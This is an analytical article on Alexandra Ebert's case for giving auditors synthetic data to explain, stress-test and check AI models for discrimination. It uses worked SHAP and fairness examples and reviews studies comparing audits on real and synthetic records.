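# Alexandra Ebert on synthetic data for explaining, auditing and testing AI

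## Who Alexandra Ebert is and what she argues

Alexandra Ebert is a specialist in data privacy and responsible AI, best known as an executive of MOSTLY AI, a Vienna company that made software for producing synthetic data. Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model that has learned the statistical patterns of a real dataset. Ebert argues that organisations should give such records to the people who check their AI models. An outsider could then examine how a model treats loan applicants, for example, without opening any real applicant's file.

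This works only if a check on the artificial records finds what a check on the real ones would have found, and if the artificial records don't expose the real people.

### Career and commercial interest

Ebert started out in marketing and economics and briefly tried software engineering, according to *MOSTLY AI*, an October 2025 profile in Electronic Specifier. She then persuaded a professor to supervise a thesis on how AI would develop in Europe under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. Her interviewees included a founder of MOSTLY AI.

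She was first the company's Chief Trust Officer, the title given in older biographies such as OECD's *Alexandra Ebert*, and later its Chief AI and Data Democratization Officer. Her position in late 2026 is uncertain. In June 2026 Syntho, a synthetic-data company in Amsterdam, bought the MOSTLY AI trademark and related assets. The announcement, reproduced in Numeum's trade directory entry *MOSTLY AI*, does not mention her.

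Ebert has also worked on policy. She has chaired an expert group on synthetic data at the IEEE, the international engineering association, and belonged to another at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists her as a business member of its expert group on AI, data and privacy. She hosts MOSTLY AI's *AI & Data Democratization Podcast* and co-wrote a research paper on fair synthetic data.

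She has a commercial interest in the argument. MOSTLY AI sold a synthetic-data platform while she was making it, and the company stood to gain customers if people accepted it. On its home page, *GenAI for tabular data*, the company told customers that they could share synthetic versions of their data "without privacy concerns", which is one of the premises her argument depends on. The company raised $31 million after its launch in 2017, as Startups Magazine reported, and the American bank Citi was a client and, through its venture arm, an investor. MOSTLY AI also published its generator software free of charge, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, according to a company release in AIwire (2025).

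### How synthetic data are made

People use the term "synthetic data" for several things, including the output of simulations. Ebert's argument concerns data that a generator makes from an existing set of real records in order to protect the people in them. In Electronic Specifier she describes the process in three steps:

1. The generator trains on the original dataset and learns its structure, its correlations and its patterns over time.
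2. It produces new records from scratch. As a set they resemble the original statistically, but none of them is a copy of a real person's record.
3. Privacy mechanisms leave out unique records, such as a billionaire's bank account or a handful of rare medical cases, and keep the broader patterns.

What the generator learns is, in effect, a joint probability distribution: how often each combination of values occurs. Take a table with only three columns, for age, income and whether the person repaid a loan. One common design splits the problem up column by column:

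P(age, income, repaid) = P(age) × P(income | age) × P(repaid | age, income)

The bar means "given". To make a record, the software draws an age, then an income from the range that people of that age tend to have, then an outcome that fits both. It might draw 34, then €41,000, then "repaid". Perhaps nobody in the original table had exactly those values, though many people came close. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a new table in which income rises with age about as steeply as in the original, provided the generator learned that relationship well. Real tables have dozens of columns, so the later probabilities depend on many earlier values, and a neural network usually estimates them.

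Older anonymisation methods modify the real rows. Masking overwrites names and account numbers, and a cautious data owner will also delete whole columns. Each remaining row still describes one real person, and somebody who knows that person's age, postcode and occupation may be able to identify it. Deleting more columns to prevent this leaves the analyst with less data. Ebert complains that these methods leave only a few usable columns and still carry a risk of re-identification. Synthetic rows do not correspond one-to-one with real people.

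According to a profile in Electronic Specifier, synthetic data preserve around 99.5% of the original information, but the profile does not define the measure. Whatever the measure, a figure for the whole table might change little even if the synthetic data badly misrepresented a group that makes up a few applicants in every thousand.

Ebert's third step is also slightly at odds with her objection that older anonymisation strips out minorities and edge cases, because her own privacy mechanisms strip out rare records too. The two positions are compatible if the mechanisms drop individuals and keep groups. The generator can learn a pattern from three thousand recent immigrants in a bank's files, but not from one applicant with an income of €20 million. It is much less clear what happens to a dozen self-employed applicants with a disability, a group an auditor may care about a good deal.

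### Transparency and explainability

Ebert separates two words that people often use interchangeably. As she drew the distinction on the DataFramed podcast in January 2024, transparency is a general account of an AI system: what it is for, what data it uses and how it works. Explainability concerns one particular decision. It means giving the reasons for that decision so that the person affected can challenge it. (Usage varies, and some researchers reserve "transparency" for access to a model's inner workings.)

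A bank could be transparent in Ebert's sense by publishing a notice that it uses a model, trained on ten years of loan records, to estimate customers' chance of repaying. A woman whose application the bank has just refused would learn very little from that notice. She needs to know that her short time in her current job counted heavily against her, so she can point out that the bank has the wrong starting date.

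Ebert argues that explanations have to serve auditors and affected people as well as developers. A developer looks for faults to fix, and the applicant asks about her own case. An auditor wants to know whether the reasons behind thousands of decisions follow a pattern that the bank should not allow. The auditor therefore needs many cases to examine, which synthetic data can provide.

### The argument in five premises

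Ebert makes her case most fully in NVIDIA's *Best Practices*, an article on the chipmaker's website for developers; NVIDIA's *Alexandra Ebert* lists it among her posts. Her reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. People can understand a complex model only by watching what it does across many realistic cases.
2. People independent of the model's builders should do the watching.
3. Privacy law and the risk to individuals keep the real records away from those people.
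4. Synthetic records lead to the same findings about the model as real ones.
5. Synthetic records expose nobody.

The conclusion is that organisations should give auditors synthetic records.

A bank might use a model to score loan applications and hire an outside auditor to find out what drives refusals. If the bank's lawyers won't let it share its 300,000 past applications, it can train a generator on them inside its own systems and send the auditor 300,000 synthetic ones instead. The auditor runs these through the scoring model, then changes one entry at a time, such as raising the time in a job from one year to three, and notes how far each score moves. (A method called SHAP, which divides a score among the features that produced it, does something similar more systematically.) The auditor might find that a gap in employment lowers scores sharply, even for applicants who have never missed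 a payment, and can report this to the bank without receiving any customer's file.

In this example, the auditor queries the bank's actual model with synthetic applicants, so if one of them loses forty points for an employment gap, the model really does respond that way to those inputs. The generator determines which applicants the auditor tries and in what proportions. Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for a statement about a single case. Averages and comparisons between groups depend on it much more, because a distorted mix of applicants will distort them.

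Ebert acknowledges in the NVIDIA article that the auditor also needs access to the model. Synthetic records don't provide that access, so a bank can still block an audit by refusing to let outsiders query its model.

On premise 1, Ebert writes that modern models, with thousands or millions of parameters, are "impossible to grasp without seeing them in action". She thinks publishing the mathematics, the code or the full training data would not help. This is plausible for deep neural networks and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models. It does not hold for a scorecard with fifteen entries, which a reader can follow line by line. Ebert seems to accept this. In *Beyond Real* (2025), an ODSC podcast episode, she recommends generating extra examples of rare events such as fraud, partly because a team can then use simpler models, "ones you can actually audit". Using simpler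 models is another way to make AI auditable, and it would make premise 1 matter less.

She told Electronic Specifier that data owners often use privacy as a "shield" when governments ask them to release data, which complicates premise 3. If she is right, privacy is sometimes a pretext, and synthetic data can help only when privacy is the real obstacle. An organisation that does not want an audit can find another reason to refuse one.

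Premises 4 and 5 have to be true of the same dataset, but satisfying one makes it harder to satisfy the other. A generator that reproduces the original data very closely may carry over details of particular people. Stronger privacy mechanisms reduce that risk by blurring or dropping unusual records, so the auditor learns less about how the model treats unusual applicants. Ebert claims that a good generator can satisfy both premises well enough, but only measurement can show whether it does.

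### Why outsiders should do the inspecting

Premise 2 is a different kind of claim, about who ought to check a model. Ebert writes in the NVIDIA article that in the early days of commercial AI, the engineers who built a model usually also validated it, using real production data. She thinks this is no longer good enough, given how models now affect people's lives, and she wants independent groups to assess the models.

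Outside inspectors are useful because whoever builds a model also chooses the tests, and an engineer who never thought about employment gaps while designing it is unlikely to think of them while testing it. Builders also want their model to pass. But outsiders know less, and may not realise that a column changed its meaning three years ago or that staff override the score in certain branches. Ebert proposes that the organisation share synthetic datasets with both internal and external inspectors.

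She also wants inspectors from a mixture of professions. She told Electronic Specifier that responsible AI "cannot be put on the shoulders of engineers and data scientists", and she would bring in lawyers, ethicists and even philosophers. In the credit example, a data scientist may notice only that postcode improves the predictions, while a lawyer would recognise that it can stand in for ethnicity. Ebert tends to conflate this mixture of professions with independence, but an organisation could have either without the other. A bank's own committee of lawyers and ethicists still works for the bank, and an outside firm may employ only statisticians.

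Ebert has also called for an ecosystem of AI assurance firms, which would audit other companies' models. Organisations already hire external auditors and certification bodies to vouch for the fairness of their algorithms, according to the NVIDIA article. Synthetic data could plausibly help these firms grow, because a firm that has to negotiate access to confidential records for every client will take on few clients, and a small firm may not manage it at all.

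An assurance firm can still lack independence because the company under examination usually pays for the work, a familiar difficulty in financial auditing. Ebert's arrangement also makes the auditor depend on the bank for the evidence against it. In the NVIDIA article, the organisation runs the generator within its own computing environment and passes on the results. The bank chooses which years of records to include and how aggressively the privacy mechanisms prune them. A careless choice could hide a problem as effectively as a dishonest one, and an auditor who never sees the original records would have trouble noticing. The free release of MOSTLY AI's software helps somewhat because an auditor can study the generator's code, but the code doesn't show which records the bank used. To check that, someone the auditor trusts would have to supervise the run or compare the synthetic table with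 the real one on the bank's premises. Premise 2 is sound, and I think most people who work on auditing would agree, but it supports a stricter procedure than the one Ebert describes.

### Which AI systems the argument covers

Ebert's main examples are models that score people using tabular data, especially in credit and insurance. She says the what-if method also applies to sales forecasts, fraud detection, text classifiers and recommendation systems. The method can be used on any type of model, but producing realistic test cases is harder than applying the method, and all her worked examples use tabular data.

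She and her company have moved towards language models and agents, but not to inspect them with synthetic data. In October 2024 MOSTLY AI launched a tool that generates synthetic text from emails, support transcripts and chatbot conversations, according to a company release in AIwire, *MOSTLY AI Launches Synthetic Text to Overcome AI Training Plateau* (2024). Customers were to use the text to train and fine-tune language models. In the ODSC episode Ebert discusses synthetic data as a secure access layer for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The agent would work with artificial records in place of confidential ones, to protect customers from the AI system.

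The audit argument is harder to apply to a chatbot or an agent than to a loan application. An auditor can vary each of a loan application's forty known fields in turn, but a conversation has no fixed fields, and what an agent does at one step changes the situation it faces at the next. A representative sample would have to cover whole sequences of events, including those the agent itself causes.

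## Explaining and stress-testing a model with synthetic records

Ebert and her company explain models with SHAP, which divides a model's score for one person among the entries in that person's record. An auditor can use it to explain a single decision or find which features matter most across a population. Auditors also want to know how often the model is right, which requires a different test. Synthetic records are much more reliable for some of these tasks than for others.

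### How SHAP divides up a score

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two features, income and debt. With neither feature known, the score is 0.30, the average for all applicants. One applicant's score is 0.20 with only her income known, 0.50 with only her debt known and 0.35 with both. Income lowers her score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes after debt, so SHAP takes the average over the two orders:

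| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then debt | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.15 |
| Debt, then income | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.125 | +0.175 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.05, the difference between her score and the average applicant's. Her income counted in her favour, but her debt counted against her slightly more.

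The general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, which is one half for each set in the example. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. According to *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, and its values coincide with the Shapley values of cooperative game theory, which date from 1952.

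A model with forty inputs usually can't run with thirty-nine of them blank, so the software needs a way to compute a score when only an applicant's income is known. A common way is to keep her income, fill in her other fields from a background dataset of other people, and average the resulting scores. An explanation of one person's score can therefore depend on other people's records.

### Ebert's demonstration on mortgage loans

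Ebert's NVIDIA article appeared while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It opens with a small demonstration using a model that predicts how a bank's customers will respond to marketing, and reports "barely any discernible differences" between SHAP results on real and synthetic customers. For the main demonstration, MOSTLY AI used loan records published by the US mortgage company Fannie Mae to generate tens of millions of synthetic loans, each with dozens of attributes. It then used the synthetic loans to inspect a model that predicts which borrowers will fall behind on payments.

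The article compares SHAP values for the real and synthetic loans and reports that both lead to the same conclusions about the model. It then looks at one ZIP code with fewer than 100 real loans, for which the generator produced ten times as many synthetic ones. Finally, it explains the model's prediction for each of four randomly generated loans by showing how much each input contributed.

Ebert's only evidence for the match is plots. She gives no correlation, average difference or other measure of error, so readers have to compare the plots by eye. This can rule out a gross failure, but a few thousand badly distorted loans would hardly show in a plot of tens of millions. Fannie Mae's data are public, so a numerical comparison would have been easy to publish and for others to check.

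### The company's census examples

MOSTLY AI gives numbers in a tutorial, but the tutorial has no byline, so it can't be attributed to Ebert. The company took 10,000 records from a US census dataset and trained a model on 80% of them to predict from nine features whether a person earns more than $50,000. It then made a synthetic version of the whole file and ran the model on that.

The tutorial measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The model reached 91.7% on the 2,000 real records held back from training and about 91% on the synthetic ones.

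In the SHAP plots, family relationship and age mattered most and sex least. The company presents the finding about sex as a useful surprise, but the finding is less reassuring than it looks because the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", from which the model can infer many people's sex.

The tutorial's code plots numerical features without the lowest and highest 1% of values, where an auditor would look for odd behaviour. The last plot also pairs SHAP values from synthetic people with entries from the real table, though according to the tutorial, readers no longer need the original data by that point. The mismatch is probably a slip, but an auditor with only the synthetic file could not run that line of code.

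In an earlier post, also without a byline, MOSTLY AI made much the same case as the NVIDIA article, in places almost word for word. The company used a model trained on about 32,000 census records, again compared plots, and reported "no notable difference". It also generated a dataset four times the size of the original to examine people aged 75 and over more closely, and explained the model's score for an invented 90-year-old woman who had the highest level of education and was still working.

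### Explaining one decision

The earlier post sums up the need for records as "no data → no explanations!" The tutorial's own code is a counterexample. It uses SHAP's explainer for models built from decision trees and gives it the model but no background dataset. According to the SHAP documentation, including an older version, the explainer then relies on the model's stored counts of how many training cases went down each branch. One record's explanation therefore depends only on the model and that record.

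This supports premise 4, since a poor generator cannot distort such an explanation, but it weakens the strong form of premise 1. If a bank refuses a woman's application, someone can run the explainer on it and tell her what counted against her, without using any synthetic records. This is a large exception because models of this type are common in credit scoring.

Other kinds of model, and other settings of the tree explainer, need a background dataset, though 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen records are enough according to the documentation. If those records are synthetic, their errors can affect the explanation. Suppose that in the two-feature example the generator produces too few people with heavy debts. The average score falls from 0.30 to 0.26, and the score with only income known falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The model and the applicant's data are unchanged, so she still scores 0.35, but her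 SHAP value for debt rises from +0.175 to +0.21, and the value for income changes from −0.125 to −0.12.

### Finding which features matter overall

Analysts usually rank features across a population by the average absolute value of each feature's SHAP values. This does require a sample of people, so premise 1 is better supported here. The ranking also depends on the mix of people in the sample. Suppose an employment gap shifts the score by 0.10 for anyone who has one and has almost no effect on everyone else. If 5% of real applicants have a gap, its average importance is 0.005. If only 3% of the synthetic applicants do, that average drops to 0.003, and the gap may rank lower even though every individual explanation is correct.

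The direct test would explain one fixed model on both datasets and measure the difference. Medical researchers have come closest, but they compare two models, one trained on real patients and one on synthetic patients:

- In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, the two models' feature rankings agreed at between 0.71 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Rankings from models trained on the same kind of data agreed at above 0.9.
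- *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* reports correlations between SHAP rankings of 0.65, 0.73 and 0.97 on three health datasets. In the 0.73 case, age fell from second place to fifth.
- In *Boosting the Predictive Power of Virus-Specific T-Cell Clinical Trials via Generative Models*, several features pushed the prediction in the opposite direction when the researchers trained only on real data. All the SHAP values were tiny, however, so some of those reversals may be noise.

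These figures probably overstate the problem for Ebert, because her auditor would query the bank's actual model and avoid the differences that come from training a second one. Still, they make "the same conclusions" look optimistic as a general rule. The main drivers of a model usually stay the same with synthetic data, but the ranking of the less important ones is less reliable, and the quality of the match varies a lot between datasets.

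A bank could check where its synthetic data differ from the real data before sharing them. In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025), researchers trained a model to tell real census records from synthetic ones, then used SHAP to see which columns helped the model identify the synthetic records. An auditor who received a list of those columns would know which rankings to distrust.

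### Measuring accuracy

Testing accuracy is the hardest of the three jobs because it requires outcomes. A synthetic applicant never had a loan, so "repaid" in her record is the generator's estimate, based on what happened to similar real people. An auditor who compares the bank's prediction with that entry is measuring how closely the bank's model and the generator agree. If both have missed the same pattern, such as seasonal workers often paying late but nearly always in full, the bank's model will still look accurate.

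The tutorial's AUC figures have this ambiguity. MOSTLY AI takes the close match as a sign that its synthetic data are accurate. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) likewise lists "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic" as one way to evaluate synthetic data. But an auditor wants to evaluate the model. If the synthetic AUC had been 80%, she could not have told whether the model or the generator was at fault.

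The company also trained its generator on the whole file, including the 8,000 records used to train the model. Models tend to do better on their training records than on new ones, and a generator can reproduce some of the quirks in those records, so the synthetic score may overstate how well the model handles new ones. Training the generator only on records held back from the model would give a cleaner test.

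*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of testing accuracy on synthetic data. The researchers trained a generator on the real test records and used it to produce many more records of small subgroups. These gave better estimates of the model's performance on those subgroups than the few real records did. The researchers concede that the synthetic records add no new information. The estimates improve because the generator learns patterns from the whole dataset and applies them to the small subgroups.

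Synthetic records should give a better estimate of a model's accuracy for a group when few real members are available. If the model is right for 80% of the group, an estimate from 25 real members has a typical error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. A large synthetic sample whose estimate is off by 3 points is more accurate than that, but less accurate than an estimate from 2,500 real members, which has a typical error of 0.8 points. The two methods are equally accurate at about 180 real members.

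Later medical studies fit this pattern. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025), large synthetic groups usually gave more accurate subgroup estimates than small real test sets. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares a synthetic set of 71,037 images and a real set of 16,761 with a large real reference set. The synthetic images did best where the smaller real set had very few cases, and the real images did better wherever there were enough of them.

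In an experiment, researchers can hold back a large real dataset and measure how far off the generator is. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived limits on how far a model's true error can fall below its error on synthetic data, and these limits tighten as the generator gets closer to reality. Measuring that closeness requires real labelled records, which only the bank has in Ebert's arrangement. An auditor should accept an accuracy figure from synthetic data only if the bank has confirmed it on real outcomes, preferably with someone independent watching.

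### Upsampling and stress tests

Stress-testing means trying a model on cases that are rarer or harder than its usual ones. Ebert's main tool for this is upsampling, which means generating more synthetic records of a small group than the real data contain. In the NVIDIA article, she writes that upsampling brings "more detail and richer insights" about the ZIP code with few loans.

Extra synthetic loans can help an auditor examine the bank's model, but they add no evidence about borrowers. The model produces a real score for each synthetic loan. With 900 of them in place of 90 real loans, an auditor may notice that the score jumps at a certain loan size, which could easily be missed with 90 scattered cases. If 9 of the 90 real borrowers fell behind, the local rate is 10%, give or take about 6 percentage points. Treating the 900 synthetic loans as real would shrink that margin to 2 points,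 even though no additional borrowers had been observed.

In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that synthetic training data cannot add information about the population beyond what is in the dataset it was generated from. They accept synthetic data for exploratory work, to come up with plausible hypotheses. An auditor could treat the jump in the ZIP code as a hypothesis and ask the bank to look for it in the real loans.

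The generator may also get a small group entirely wrong. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) describes a check in which researchers train a generator on half the real records, then find each synthetic minority record's nearest neighbour in the other half. If many of those neighbours belong to the majority, the generator is producing majority cases with a minority label, and upsampling will only produce more of them.

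A generator can also imitate a change in the whole population, which Ebert's examples do not attempt. Van Breugel and colleagues choose a new distribution for one column, such as an older set of applicants, and let the generator fill in the rest:

P(new population) = P_new(age) × P(all other columns | age)

A bank can use this method to estimate how its model might perform if its customers were older. The method assumes that everything else still depends on age as it did before. A recession would break that assumption, because people with the same age, income and debts would default more often. A generator trained on data from good years would have no examples of this to learn from.

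### Rare people and privacy filters

Ebert wants validation to reach "under-represented and most vulnerable minority segments", yet the privacy mechanisms she recommends remove the rarest people before the generator is trained. In Tech.eu's *The future of AI innovation starts with synthetic data* (2025), she suggests roughly that these mechanisms would remove five people with an extremely rare disease but can keep patterns shared by 20, 30 or 50 people. A group of a dozen would fall between these examples.

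According to *Privacy-protection mechanisms*, part of MOSTLY AI's documentation, the software by default replaces rare categories, such as an unusual job title, with the label "_RARE_", and removes extreme numbers and dates. It also shortens unusually long customer histories, such as those with thousands of transactions. Each of these protections can spoil a stress test. The bank's model has never been given an applicant whose occupation is "_RARE_", so its response shows how it handles an unknown value, not how it treats, for example, a lighthouse keeper. A customer with a very long list of transactions may be exactly the case on which an auditor wants to test a fraud detector.

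Defenders of synthetic data can fairly reply that an auditor can invent outliers by hand. She can enter an income of €20 million, or build a case like the company's 90-year-old worker, and a tree explainer will explain the score as precisely as it would any other. This is a good way to find absurd behaviour, such as a risk score that rises with income. It requires no generator, only access to the model and a list of its input fields.

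An invented case has no real outcome, so the auditor learns what the model predicts for the 90-year-old but not whether the prediction is right. She also can't tell how many such people apply, or whether the other entries she made up would ever occur together. Her biggest difficulty is knowing what to invent, because real records contain combinations that nobody would think to test. If the audit is about rare cases, someone will have to examine real ones under supervision.

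### Upsampling to allow simpler models

In the ODSC episode, Ebert also recommended upsampling so that teams can train simpler models that people can audit directly. The reasoning is sensible but limited. With 50 frauds among 100,000 transactions, a simple model can be right 99.95% of the time by never predicting fraud, and adding fraud examples increases the training penalty for ignoring fraud.

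Three of her former colleagues at MOSTLY AI have tested part of this. In *Improving Predictions on Highly Unbalanced Data Using Open Source Synthetic Data Upsampling*, Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2025) found that training on upsampled data consistently produced models among the best performers, especially when a dataset mixed numbers with categories and contained very few minority cases. Their result concerns predictive performance, though. Testing Ebert's claim requires checking whether a simple model trained on upsampled data matches a complex one on real cases that were in neither model's training data.

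It is also uncertain how much the generator contributes. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which synthetic data made from the original dataset did about as well as methods that need much less computation, or at most modestly better. One of those methods repeats the rare records, and another, SMOTE, creates new ones by interpolating between them. If repeating the 50 frauds works nearly as well, a bank can build its simpler model without synthetic data.

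## Whether an audit on synthetic data finds discrimination

Ebert claims that ordinary synthetic data keep the biases of the original data, so fairness experts outside an organisation can find them. This applies premise 4 to discrimination. Researchers have now run the same audits on real and synthetic records, and disparities in the real records often did not show up in the synthetic ones.

### How a generator can hide a gap

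The simplest measure is the demographic parity difference, which subtracts one group's rate of favourable decisions from another's:

Difference = P(approved | woman) − P(approved | man)

If a bank's model approves 480 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men, the difference in approval rates is 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12. Zero means parity, and researchers often report only the size of the gap. An auditor can use a gap to decide where to look for discrimination, but the gap alone does not prove it.

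The model can produce this gap without using sex at all. Suppose it approves 80% of applicants who have been in their job a long time and 40% of everyone else. Half of the men have long tenure, but only a fifth of the women do. Now suppose the generator learns the link between sex and tenure too weakly:

| | Men with long tenure | Women with long tenure | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
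| Real applicants | 50% | 20% | 60% | 48% | 0.12 |
| Synthetic applicants | 40% | 30% | 56% | 52% | 0.04 |

In both datasets, 35% of applicants overall have long tenure, so checking that column would reveal no problem. Each individual score is also correct, but the auditor sees only a third of the gap.

### Audits of a parole model and a health-insurance model

In *Access Denied* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of two models. One predicted which of about 25,000 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the audit compared Black and White parolees. The other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, and the audit compared White residents with Black and Native American ones. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit, repeated this split 100 times, and resampled the audit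 records to get a 95% interval for the real disparity.

They then trained four generators (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN, CopulaGAN and PrivBayes) on real audit records. Each generator produced 100 synthetic samples per dataset, with 7,500 records in each parole sample and 20,000 in each health-insurance sample. The researchers measured the disparity on every sample and counted how often it fell inside the real interval.

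In the main results, which cover three of the generators and one measure per dataset, at most 8% of the synthetic estimates fell inside, and almost none did where the real disparity was large. Whenever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic data understated it, sometimes by enough that an auditor could have missed it or misidentified which group the model favoured. PrivBayes data indicated parity regardless of the real disparity.

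The appendix has some much better figures, up to 84% for PrivBayes on the parole model. But that figure comes from a case with little disparity between groups, where a generator whose data always shows parity will look accurate.

The test is also strict, since an estimate can miss a narrow interval and still be useful, but small samples of real records did better on it. On the main measure for the parole model, 18% to 24% of estimates from samples of about 230 real records fell inside the interval, compared with at most 14% of estimates from samples of 7,500 synthetic records for any of the generators. Estimates from the real samples scattered around the true value, while those from the synthetic samples erred towards zero, so generating more records would not have helped. The researchers write that synthetic data "is not the answer" in their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access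 for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025).

They had far better results with differentially private group totals. The organisation counts how many of the model's positive and negative predictions were right and wrong in each group, then adds random noise to each count before releasing it. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon means more noise and stronger privacy. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise typically changes a count by about two people, which hardly matters in a group of thousands. On the full audit sets, every estimate at that setting fell inside the real interval. With only 1,000 records and an epsilon of 0.5 or 1, between 8% and 65% of estimates fell inside it, though the researchers thought even these estimates were very unlikely to mislead an auditor.

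Totals work well because the organisation runs the model on real people and alters only the final counts, but somebody has to choose the groups in advance. An auditor can't learn about women over 60 from totals by sex. She can pick those women out of a synthetic table, but she can't tell whether the answer is right. Kulynych and colleagues point out that neither the data holder nor the user generally knows which properties of the original a synthetic dataset reproduces. The bank could check the gap for women over 60 against its real records before sharing the table, but then it could publish the real gap itself.

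The large disparities in the Oxford study were artificial. Both models originally showed fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers made a second version of each case by changing people's recorded race. They assigned 95% of those with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. Race then depended on the model's output, which is a complicated function of many features, so a generator could reproduce the gap only by learning something close to that function. In ordinary data, race tends to correlate with things like neighbourhood and income, and these patterns are simpler to learn. The high-disparity test was therefore probably harder for the generators than a real audit would be. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

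This objection does not apply to the low-disparity cases, which kept people's recorded race and also went badly. But the study leaves out the case an auditor would care about most, a sizeable gap that arose naturally.

### A study in favour of synthetic audits

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, did test naturally occurring gaps, and they recommend synthetic audits. They set epsilon to 1 and used three public datasets:

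- Adult has about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the models predict who earns more than $50,000.
- COMPAS has about 7,000 people from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.
- Diabetes has about 100,000 patients, and the model predicts who will return to hospital.

Yuan and Wang ran existing models on the real records and on 100 synthetic versions of each dataset, then compared six measures of disparity between the sexes. The average error was below 0.1 for every model. They concluded that synthetic data approximate the original data well for fairness.

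Their tables are less encouraging. These are the demographic parity gaps:

| Dataset and model | Gap on real data | Gap on synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, random forest | 0.1933 | 0.0114 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0139 | 0.0047 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1721 | 0.0046 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.1310 | 0.0809 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0015 |

Suppose an auditor accepts gaps of up to 0.05. On real data the random forest for Adult fails by a wide margin, but on synthetic data it passes easily. The same happens with the nearest-neighbours model. The COMPAS gap is more than a third smaller on synthetic data, but the model still fails.

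An average error below 0.1 is also easy to achieve, because many of the real disparities were small. Reporting zero for all six measures, without looking at any data, would have achieved this for four of the five models. For the Adult random forest, reporting zero would have given an average error of about 0.092, compared with 0.078 for the synthetic data.

Synthetic data also made some gaps look larger. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between the rates at which the COMPAS model wrongly flagged men and women was 0.0249 on real data and 0.0802 on synthetic data. Among people who did reoffend, the gap in correct flags rose from 0.0177 to 0.0825. An auditor using the same 0.05 limit would have reported two problems that do not appear in the real records. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) describes a similar mixture in hospital records, where the synthetic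 data lost the original race bias and introduced new ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that the real gap is at least as large as the synthetic one.

The design of Yuan and Wang's generator probably explains much of the loss. It measures each column and the strongest links between pairs of columns, which it arranges as a tree. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, and a tree keeps only 14 of them. If the link between sex and income is not among the 14, the synthetic data can reproduce it only through other columns, such as marital status, and usually in a weaker form.

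Yuan and Wang report that the synthetic data become more accurate if the auditor sets the generator to preserve the link between group and outcome. This reduced the error even for the measures with the largest errors on COMPAS, though they give no figures. The change takes little effort, and a bank could make it for every group an auditor is likely to ask about. However, it preserves the link between group and recorded outcome, while an auditor wants the link between group and the model's prediction, which may be different.

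### Whether a better generator would find the gap

Ebert can reply that neither study tested MOSTLY AI's generator, and that generators vary in quality. The second point is certainly true.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) had better results with synthetic test data in *Beyond Internal Data*. They consider a bank that does not record its applicants' race. Their method combines the bank's table of occupations, savings and loan outcomes with a census table of occupations and race, and generates synthetic applicants with all four attributes. In tests based on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, disparities measured on the synthetic records closely matched those in the real data.

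They also checked how well the synthetic Adult data reproduced the real combinations of race and income. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, their methods scored 0.002 and CTGAN scored 0.132, even though CTGAN had learned from the complete records. A baseline that treated every column as independent scored 0.005. Since CTGAN is one of the generators in the Oxford study, some of that study's poor results may come from weak generators rather than from synthetic data itself.

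In its simplest form, the method assumes that people in the same occupation have similar savings whatever their race. If Black applicants have less in savings than White applicants in the same jobs, the synthetic data will leave out that difference and any disparity it causes.

MOSTLY AI's generator also beat CTGAN in a benchmark run by NIST, the US standards agency. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (Sen, Task and colleagues, 2023) scored synthetic census records on how closely the frequency of each combination of values matched the original data, with 1,000 points for a perfect match. The company's then-current proprietary generator scored 921, about as close to the original as a random 30% of the real records. CTGAN scored 775, about as close as a random 5%. NIST warns that the benchmark is not suitable for evaluating products, and the score measures general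 accuracy, not a model's disparity.

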